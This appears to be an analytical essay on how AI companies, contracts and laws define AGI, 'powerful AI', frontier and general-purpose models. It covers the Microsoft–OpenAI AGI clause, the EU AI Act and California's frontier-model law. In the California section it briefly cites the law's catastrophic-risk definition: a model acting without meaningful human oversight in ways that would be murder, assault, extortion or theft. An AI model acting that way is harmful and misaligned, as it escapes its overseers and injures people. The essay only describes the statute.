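Legg's number is as much a judgment as Brockman's 70 to 80%, but it is easier to interpret. It is the probability that an event will happen by a given date, and Legg has described both the event and a way to test for it. Brockman estimated how much of the necessary progress had been made, but he gave no unit for measuring it.

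Other people at Google define AGI differently. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, says it must have every human cognitive ability. Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. Senior people at Google could therefore agree completely about what its models can do but disagree about whether AGI has existed since the first large language models, might be a year or two away, or requires the abilities of an Einstein.

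Legg urged caution as he launched the DeepMind Institute, which aims to broaden the public discussion of AGI. According to CNA, the institute will cover science, education, policy, philosophy and human flourishing, and its first three essays deal with AI safety, economic policy and principles for a "new utopianism". Legg had reasons to call the claims premature, just as Brockman had reasons to make them, because a rival had just claimed to have reached AGI first and an institute that studies its arrival has more to do if it hasn't happened yet. The best evidence that Legg meant what he said is that he has kept roughly the same forecast for more than a decade.

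### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Fortune (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", which he said could arrive by 2027. In an October 2024 essay, he described it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It would use a computer as a remote worker does, carry out tasks that take days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at once. He compared it to a country of geniuses in a data centre.

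Powerful AI is a much higher standard than most definitions of AGI. A system that matched the median person at every cognitive task would count as AGI under Genewein and colleagues' definition but fall far short of powerful AI. So if Anthropic said that powerful AI didn't exist yet and OpenAI said that AGI did, both could be right, even if their models were equally capable.

Unlike Altman and Brockman, Amodei gave a comparison group, Nobel Prize winners, but "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is hard to measure. Laureates win for one or two discoveries, often after decades of work, and most would be unremarkable outside their own subject. Someone testing for powerful AI would have to decide whether to compare the system with a chemistry laureate on a chemistry exam or on the chance of making a new discovery.

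Anthropic also uses "transformative AI", particularly when describing its mission as helping the world through the transition to it. People who study the future of AI generally use the phrase for AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition is based on AI's effects and doesn't require generality or human-level ability. Several narrow systems could be transformative if they designed most new medicines and ran most factories, as could a weak general system if it was cheap enough and everyone used it.

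### Huang's two announcements

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies train their models on, has said twice in 2026 that AGI has arrived. In the spring, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already achieved it. R&D World reported that his working definition was an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app is popular only briefly and then "kind of dies away". He conceded that 100,000 such agents would have no chance of building a company like Nvidia.

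Checking whether an agent has met this definition is fairly easy, but success would be weak evidence of generality because apps sometimes become popular by luck. If 100,000 agents each had a one in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 63%, even though almost all of them would fail. Huang was judging AI by its best result, while Brockman's "floor" depends on its worst, and this difference is enough to explain why they gave different answers about AGI that spring.

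Huang's second announcement, after OpenAI introduced Astra, was "AGI has arrived". Brockman shared it and wrote that the AGI era was beginning, whichever recent or upcoming model people preferred to count as its start. He also credited OpenAI's close partners, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. The AGI Society noted that neither man had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

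Gary Marcus objected that Huang was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He applied the ten-part test that he and Miles Brundage had proposed, and said Astra passed one or two parts. That test is hard and is also only two people's choice, but they published it before Astra existed, so Marcus couldn't have adjusted it to get the result he wanted.

### Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

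Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's consumer AI division, came closest to naming a stage between ordinary AI and AGI. In 2023, before joining Microsoft, he proposed the term "artificial capable intelligence" for systems that can achieve complicated goals with little human help. He suggested testing a system by giving it $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn the money into $1 million within a few months by selling things online.

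Artificial capable intelligence is a step below AGI in Suleyman's scheme, but it isn't sub-human in any ordinary sense, since few people could pass his test. Like Huang's definition, the test uses money as the measure, but it requires one agent to do the whole job on request, which is much better evidence of skill than one success among thousands of attempts. Since 2025 Suleyman has talked more about "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays under human control and serves people.

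Meta's vocabulary has moved in the same direction. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, used to say that the company was "building full general intelligence" to power its products, according to Fortune. In 2025 he renamed Meta's AI effort Meta Superintelligence Labs and began to promise "personal superintelligence", an assistant that helps each person pursue their own goals. Brockman uses a more modest term, "personal AGI", for much the same product.

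The name of Meta's laboratory describes what it hopes to build, not what it has built. More than a year after the renaming, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Amazon has gone further in using such a term as a mere label. From 2023, it had an organisation called AGI that built its general-purpose models, including the Nova family. Someone there could work on making synthetic speech sound less robotic, and their job title would not imply that AGI existed.

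### One Chinese term for two English ones

The usual Chinese translation of AGI, 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*), is also ambiguous. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and *tōngyòng* means "general" in the sense of being usable for many purposes, as in the Chinese for "general-purpose computer". A translator could therefore render the phrase as "general AI", "general-purpose AI" or "AGI".

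Journalists writing in Chinese often add "AGI" after the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, to make the meaning clear. In September 2026, for example, the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) reported in *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* that OpenAI was 80% of the way to 通用人工智能（AGI）. Companies such as DeepSeek, whose stated aim is AGI, often use the English abbreviation even in Chinese sentences.

Official documents usually don't distinguish between general AI and human-level AI. When the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo called in April 2023 for attention to the development of 通用人工智能, some translators wrote "artificial general intelligence" and others "general artificial intelligence". English readers might conclude from the first translation that China's leaders had joined a race to match the human mind, and from the second that they wanted more systems like ChatGPT. The Chinese phrase doesn't imply human-level ability,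 so it could describe a sub-human general system.

Chinese executives have also raised their aims. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, named AGI as the company's main goal in early 2025 and was talking about ASI by autumn.

### What companies call weaker systems

None of these companies regularly uses the word "sub-human". OpenAI's charter and Altman's 2026 principles don't use it, and neither document has a name for a system that is general but below human level. The charter refers only to the time "before AGI". Google DeepMind's "Emerging AGI" is the main example of a name for such a system, but it comes from a research paper, and Google doesn't sell Gemini under that name.

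The words that companies do use describe other things:

| Label | What it describes | Could the system be below human level? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | How the model compares with other models | Yes |
| Assistant | Its role | Yes |
| Agent | Whether it can act by itself | Yes |
| Tool | Who is in charge | Yes |
| Personal AGI | Its role, with a hint of great ability | Depends on the meaning of AGI |

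The label "frontier model" depends on how a model compares with other models, not with people. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 because it was better than nearly every other model, though it was worse than skilled adults at most tasks. The same label applies in late 2026 to models that can prove theorems no human had proved.

Companies avoid "sub-human" for the obvious reason that they don't want to tell customers a product is less capable than a person, and also because the term no longer accurately describes a whole system. Brockman's remark that AI was superhuman at many tasks but struggled with some basic ones is more informative, and he made it to a journalist while promoting his company's products. Executives are evidently willing to admit specific weaknesses, even if they avoid a label that judges the whole system by them.

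### Two imaginary systems

Applying the executives' definitions to the same two hypothetical systems shows how much the definitions differ. One is a steady system that does every cognitive task about as well as a typical adult and never better. The other is an erratic system that beats the world's leading experts at 80% of the tasks people do at a computer but fails the other 20%, including some that almost any adult can do. The erratic system runs as 100,000 copies, one of which has created an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars.

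| Definition | Is the steady system AGI (or "powerful AI")? | Is the erratic system? |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, spring 2026 | No | Yes |
| Brockman's "floor" | Yes | No |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's charter | No | Perhaps |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | No | Probably |

Whether the erratic system meets the charter's definition depends on how much valuable work people do at computers and on whether the system can work unsupervised. Amodei's definition allows for some failures because it requires superiority only in most fields.

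No definition in the table clearly accepts both machines, and the leading systems of 2026 are much more like the erratic machine. This helps to explain how Legg could call claims that AGI had arrived premature while Huang insisted that it had, though Huang should still have repeated his definition in September.

### Is "AGI" a marketing term?

Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI used it as one when it launched Astra. He expected every headline to repeat Brockman's line about the AGI era, and he blamed OpenAI for much of the confusion about the word. Tech Trenches similarly charges that OpenAI turned a testable claim into a mood that people can't test. Altman had come close to agreeing a few days before the launch.

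The timing supports the charge, since Brockman welcomed the AGI era while presenting a new product, and Huang sells the chips that such products need. Neither gave a standard that Astra had met. Brockman may have been sincere, but a company seeking attention without having to prove anything would have said much the same thing.

Some evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that OpenAI uses the term AGI only to sell products. Its chief executive has called the term sloppy, not useful and irrelevant, and has denied a rumour that the company had secretly built AGI. OpenAI's headline for customers was about a new generation of intelligence.

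Marketing can explain anything an executive might say if both bold and modest statements count as marketing. A critic could explain these facts that way too, since saying that AGI will "matter much less" than people expect might reassure regulators, and a modest launch page loses little publicity when newspapers are already quoting the president. It is more useful to ask whether each claim is clear enough to be wrong. Legg's forecast is clear enough, and so was Huang's definition in the spring, though it was a poor one. The announcements in September were too vague to be wrong.

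Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has offered the more charitable explanation that a goal can seem clear from far away and become vague as people get closer to it. In 2018, "human-level AI" seemed to describe a single level of ability because every system was so far below it. Once models could beat experts at some tasks but fail at easy ones, people had to decide which tasks mattered, and they disagreed.

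Brockman described much the same experience. He told Stratechery that OpenAI had first imagined a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He told Fortune that AGI had instead come in bits and pieces. Agüera y Arcas and Legg also disagree about whether AGI has arrived, although they work for the same company and neither was launching a model. Such disagreement is what we would expect if Irving's explanation is right.

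Irving seems right about why the term became vague, but his explanation doesn't justify announcing that AGI has arrived. A company can still say whether a model meets a specific criterion, even if the boundary of AGI is unclear. OpenAI set such a criterion in 2018, when it wrote that AGI would outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It could have published Astra's results on GDPval and listed the occupations in which the model did and didn't beat experienced workers.

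## What do the labels decide in contracts and law?

For nearly seven years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Lawmakers in the European Union and California did not use a human-level standard in their rules for AI models, so those rules can cover a model that is less capable than people.

### The AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. This fitted OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, since no single company would hold the rights to it.

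The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The definition in OpenAI's charter is the same except that it says "systems" instead of "a system". The singular means that several narrow programs could not meet the contract's definition together, but the rest of the wording is as vague as the charter's.

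Because the definition was so loose, it mattered a great deal who applied it. The clause depended on a declaration by OpenAI's own board, according to eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence Key to OpenAI & Microsoft Rift* (2025), which summarises a report in Wired. OpenAI could therefore have freed itself from obligations to Microsoft by declaring that it had achieved AGI. A definition proposed by OpenAI's researchers could also affect the contract. Wired reported that an unpublished OpenAI paper on AGI could complicate the companies' negotiations.

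### AGI as $100 billion in profit

In December 2024, The Information reported on a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. According to the passage Willison quotes, the companies agreed that OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

heise online's *General artificial intelligence* gives a slightly different version, in which a model becomes AGI as soon as it generates at least $100 billion in profit. The difference matters. "Only when" makes the profit a necessary condition, so a very profitable chess program would not automatically be AGI, whereas "as soon as" makes profit enough. The version Willison quotes also requires only the *ability* to generate the money, which somebody would have to forecast. It is probably the better guide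 because it comes directly from the original report.

In either version, the figure is a poor measure of intelligence. A system worse than a typical adult at most tasks could earn $100 billion by making $10 a year from each of a billion users for ten years, while one better than everyone at everything might never earn that much if competitors sold equally good systems cheaply. The amount also depended on what OpenAI owed its investors, so a smaller debt would have lowered the threshold for AGI without any change in the technology.

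The condition makes more sense as a commercial term, because it would have stopped OpenAI's board from declaring AGI and ending Microsoft's access before the early investors could expect their full return.

### The expert panel and the end of the clause

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement. Any declaration of AGI would still come from OpenAI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies had not said who would be on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant.

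The panel was an improvement because OpenAI could no longer settle the question alone. But without a published criterion, the experts would have had to choose a definition themselves, and their choice could have decided the result. The process also began with a declaration by OpenAI, so the company could apparently have delayed it for as long as it wanted.

The agreement also made AGI less important by extending Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even for models built after AGI. Several other terms still depended on AGI until the companies amended the agreement on 27 April 2026:

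| Term | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive until AGI; rights last through 2032 | Not exclusive; lasts through 2032 |
| Access to OpenAI's models for other companies' software | Only through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, until AGI | Through any cloud provider |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
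| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The amendment came two months after OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, were unchanged. Microsoft (2026) presented the amendment as a way to simplify the partnership. The announcement from OpenAI (2026) doesn't mention AGI, but it describes the remaining payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

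Willison inferred from that phrase that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* is more cautious, noting that the companies did not explain the change or make clear whether the panel still had a role. Brockman said in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, which supports Willison's reading, though this came from only one of the two parties.

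Under the October 2025 terms, Brockman's welcome to "the AGI era" could have started an argument over whether OpenAI had formally declared AGI, with its payments to Microsoft at stake. The amendment had removed that risk by September 2026, but this doesn't show that it changed what he said.

### Why a weak model can be "general-purpose" in EU law

The EU's AI Act requires a general-purpose AI model to have significant generality, be competent at many tasks, and be suitable for building into a variety of other systems. The Act does not measure generality or competence against people. For example, a model's translations could be competent enough to be useful even if a professional translator would do much better.

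In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose. A model likely qualifies if its developer used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this figure because training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a large amount of data typically takes about that many operations. A model can pass the test and still be too narrow to count as general-purpose, and one of the Commission's examples is a model that can only transcribe speech.

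OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, shows how low this bar is. It had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³

Training GPT-3 took about three times as much computing power as the Commission's figure. GPT-3 could write, translate, summarise and answer questions, but it usually got the answer wrong when asked to add two four-digit numbers. A new model with the same abilities would probably still be a general-purpose AI model under the Act, even though it would be worse than a typical adult at many tasks. Its developer would generally have to document how it works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

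Even such a weak model may need regulating, because other companies can build it into hundreds of products, and its faults can then appear in all of them. It could then do more damage than a much better model that few people can afford.

The Act has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk". A model can qualify by matching or exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Act presumes that it does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This standard compares models with each other, so the best ones could meet it even if every model were below human level.

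### California's "frontier models"

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, also classifies models by both generality and computing power. It defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. That is about 300 times as many as GPT-3 needed, so a model like GPT-3 would not be a frontier model in California, even though it would be general-purpose in Europe.

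A frontier model could still be below human level. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on bad data might be worse than a typical adult at most tasks, but the law would cover it. A much better model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would not be a frontier model under the law. The law does compare AI with people when it defines catastrophic risk, but it compares their conduct rather than their ability. Catastrophic risk includes a model acting without meaningful human oversight in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them.

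Computing power is useful to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training begins, without testing a sample of adults for comparison. But more efficient algorithms let developers build stronger models with less computing, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes a worse guide to ability. California's legislature anticipated this and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

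### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On 29 September 2026, President Trump issued an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" on their websites and in letters, reports and policy documents (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The full text, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in a federal statute, so the label covers every system that meets the statute's definition of AI.

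That statute, reproduced in CounselStack's *Definitions*, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives set by people. It doesn't require generality or a particular level of ability, so a program that recommends films could qualify. Under the order, a great many systems fit the description "sub-human superintelligence", even though the phrase is a contradiction in the usual sense of the words.

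MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump mainly objected to the word "artificial", which he told the United Nations makes the technology "sound fake". According to a White House fact sheet, the new name also conveys the technology's "true capabilities". The order applies the name to spam filters as well as to models that prove famous theorems, though the fact sheet's description might be reasonable only for the latter.

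The order has little direct legal effect. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order changes no statute, places no duties on private parties and sets no penalties. The order could matter more later, because Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. Only Congress could adopt the proposal, but a broader or narrower definition would change which products fall under every law that uses the current one.

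The new name, "Super Intelligence", has made federal documents harder to search and interpret. The National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* warns companies that a document that never mentions AI may still be about AI under the new term. Agencies also use both terms. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that the Department of Energy had announced awards for "Super Intelligence" research, although half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. The day after Trump's order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged*.

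The confusion could become more serious if Congress considers Senator Bernie Sanders's call to ban superintelligence. His ban would apply to machines that surpass the best human minds in nearly every field if the word has its usual sense, but to film recommendations if it has the order's sense. A bill would presumably include its own definition, but voters who had heard only the name could easily misunderstand it. Giella also reports that Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to use "SI" only for leading language models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it, which would make the label depend on ability again.

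### Who should set the threshold, and who should certify it?

If a contract or law depends on whether a system counts as AGI, the choice of definition can decide the outcome. In June 2026, J. E. Aguilera Briones demonstrated this in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* by testing the claim that generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones built the claim from arguments common between 2023 and 2025, and judged it against five kinds of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

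| What the definition measures | Does the claim pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on cognitive tasks | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough | AI beats educated adults on many tasks |
| Economic work, as in OpenAI's charter | Undecided | No evidence that AI can replace workers broadly |
| Position on Google DeepMind's grid | No | The grid rates the models as Emerging AGI |
| Range of human mental abilities, as in Hendrycks and colleagues | No | The models have serious gaps, especially in memory |
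| Efficiency at learning new skills, as in Chollet's work | No | The best 2025 competition entry solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles |

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues use the same comparison group, but they require a system to match it across all ten of their domains, while the claim requires success only on "many" tasks. Someone using the phrase can therefore make a system seem to meet the stricter standard when it has met only the easier one.

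Aguilera Briones also rated the definitions on whether they provide a clear test, require breadth, take a position on autonomy, specify a comparison group and stay stable over time. The performance definition scored worst, with "partial" for its test and "low" for everything else.

These ratings are weak evidence by themselves. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored everything alone, and acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other people would reach the same results. Aguilera Briones also put together the performance definition from common phrases, which is partly why it is vague. A careful supporter of that definition could have named the tasks and the humans in advance. The evidence on learning is out of date because leading models have since beaten people at ARC-AGI-3.

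The more useful part of the framework is its set of questions about power over a threshold: who wrote it, who certifies that a system has met it, who benefits from the verdict, whether outsiders can check the verdict or appeal against it, and who can change the threshold. The original AGI clause did badly on these questions because OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration that its own board would make. The 2025 panel brought in outside certifiers, but the public still couldn't inspect the whole arrangement or appeal against the panel's decision.

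Aguilera Briones is particularly concerned about countries that adopt definitions written elsewhere. If a law took effect when AGI arrived, and the government accepted OpenAI's word that it had, OpenAI would in effect decide when the law began. A government could still use a foreign definition safely if it had the expertise to test systems against that definition and the freedom to reject later changes. Aguilera Briones discloses a professional interest in this conclusion, which supports the author's wider research programme.

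A company that benefits from the verdict on whether a system is AGI shouldn't be the one to deliver it. The company can still write a good definition, and its experts know a great deal about what the systems can do. But in a driving test, the government sets the standard and an examiner applies it, not the learner. A fair test for AGI would need someone to fix the tasks, the comparison group and the pass mark before seeing any results, and independent testers to run it.

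Elected lawmakers wrote the definitions in Europe and California, but the laws rely largely on developers to report how much computing power they use. A regulator could in principle check these reports against records of which chips a developer used and how long they ran. Checking whether a model is as capable as a well-educated adult would be much harder.
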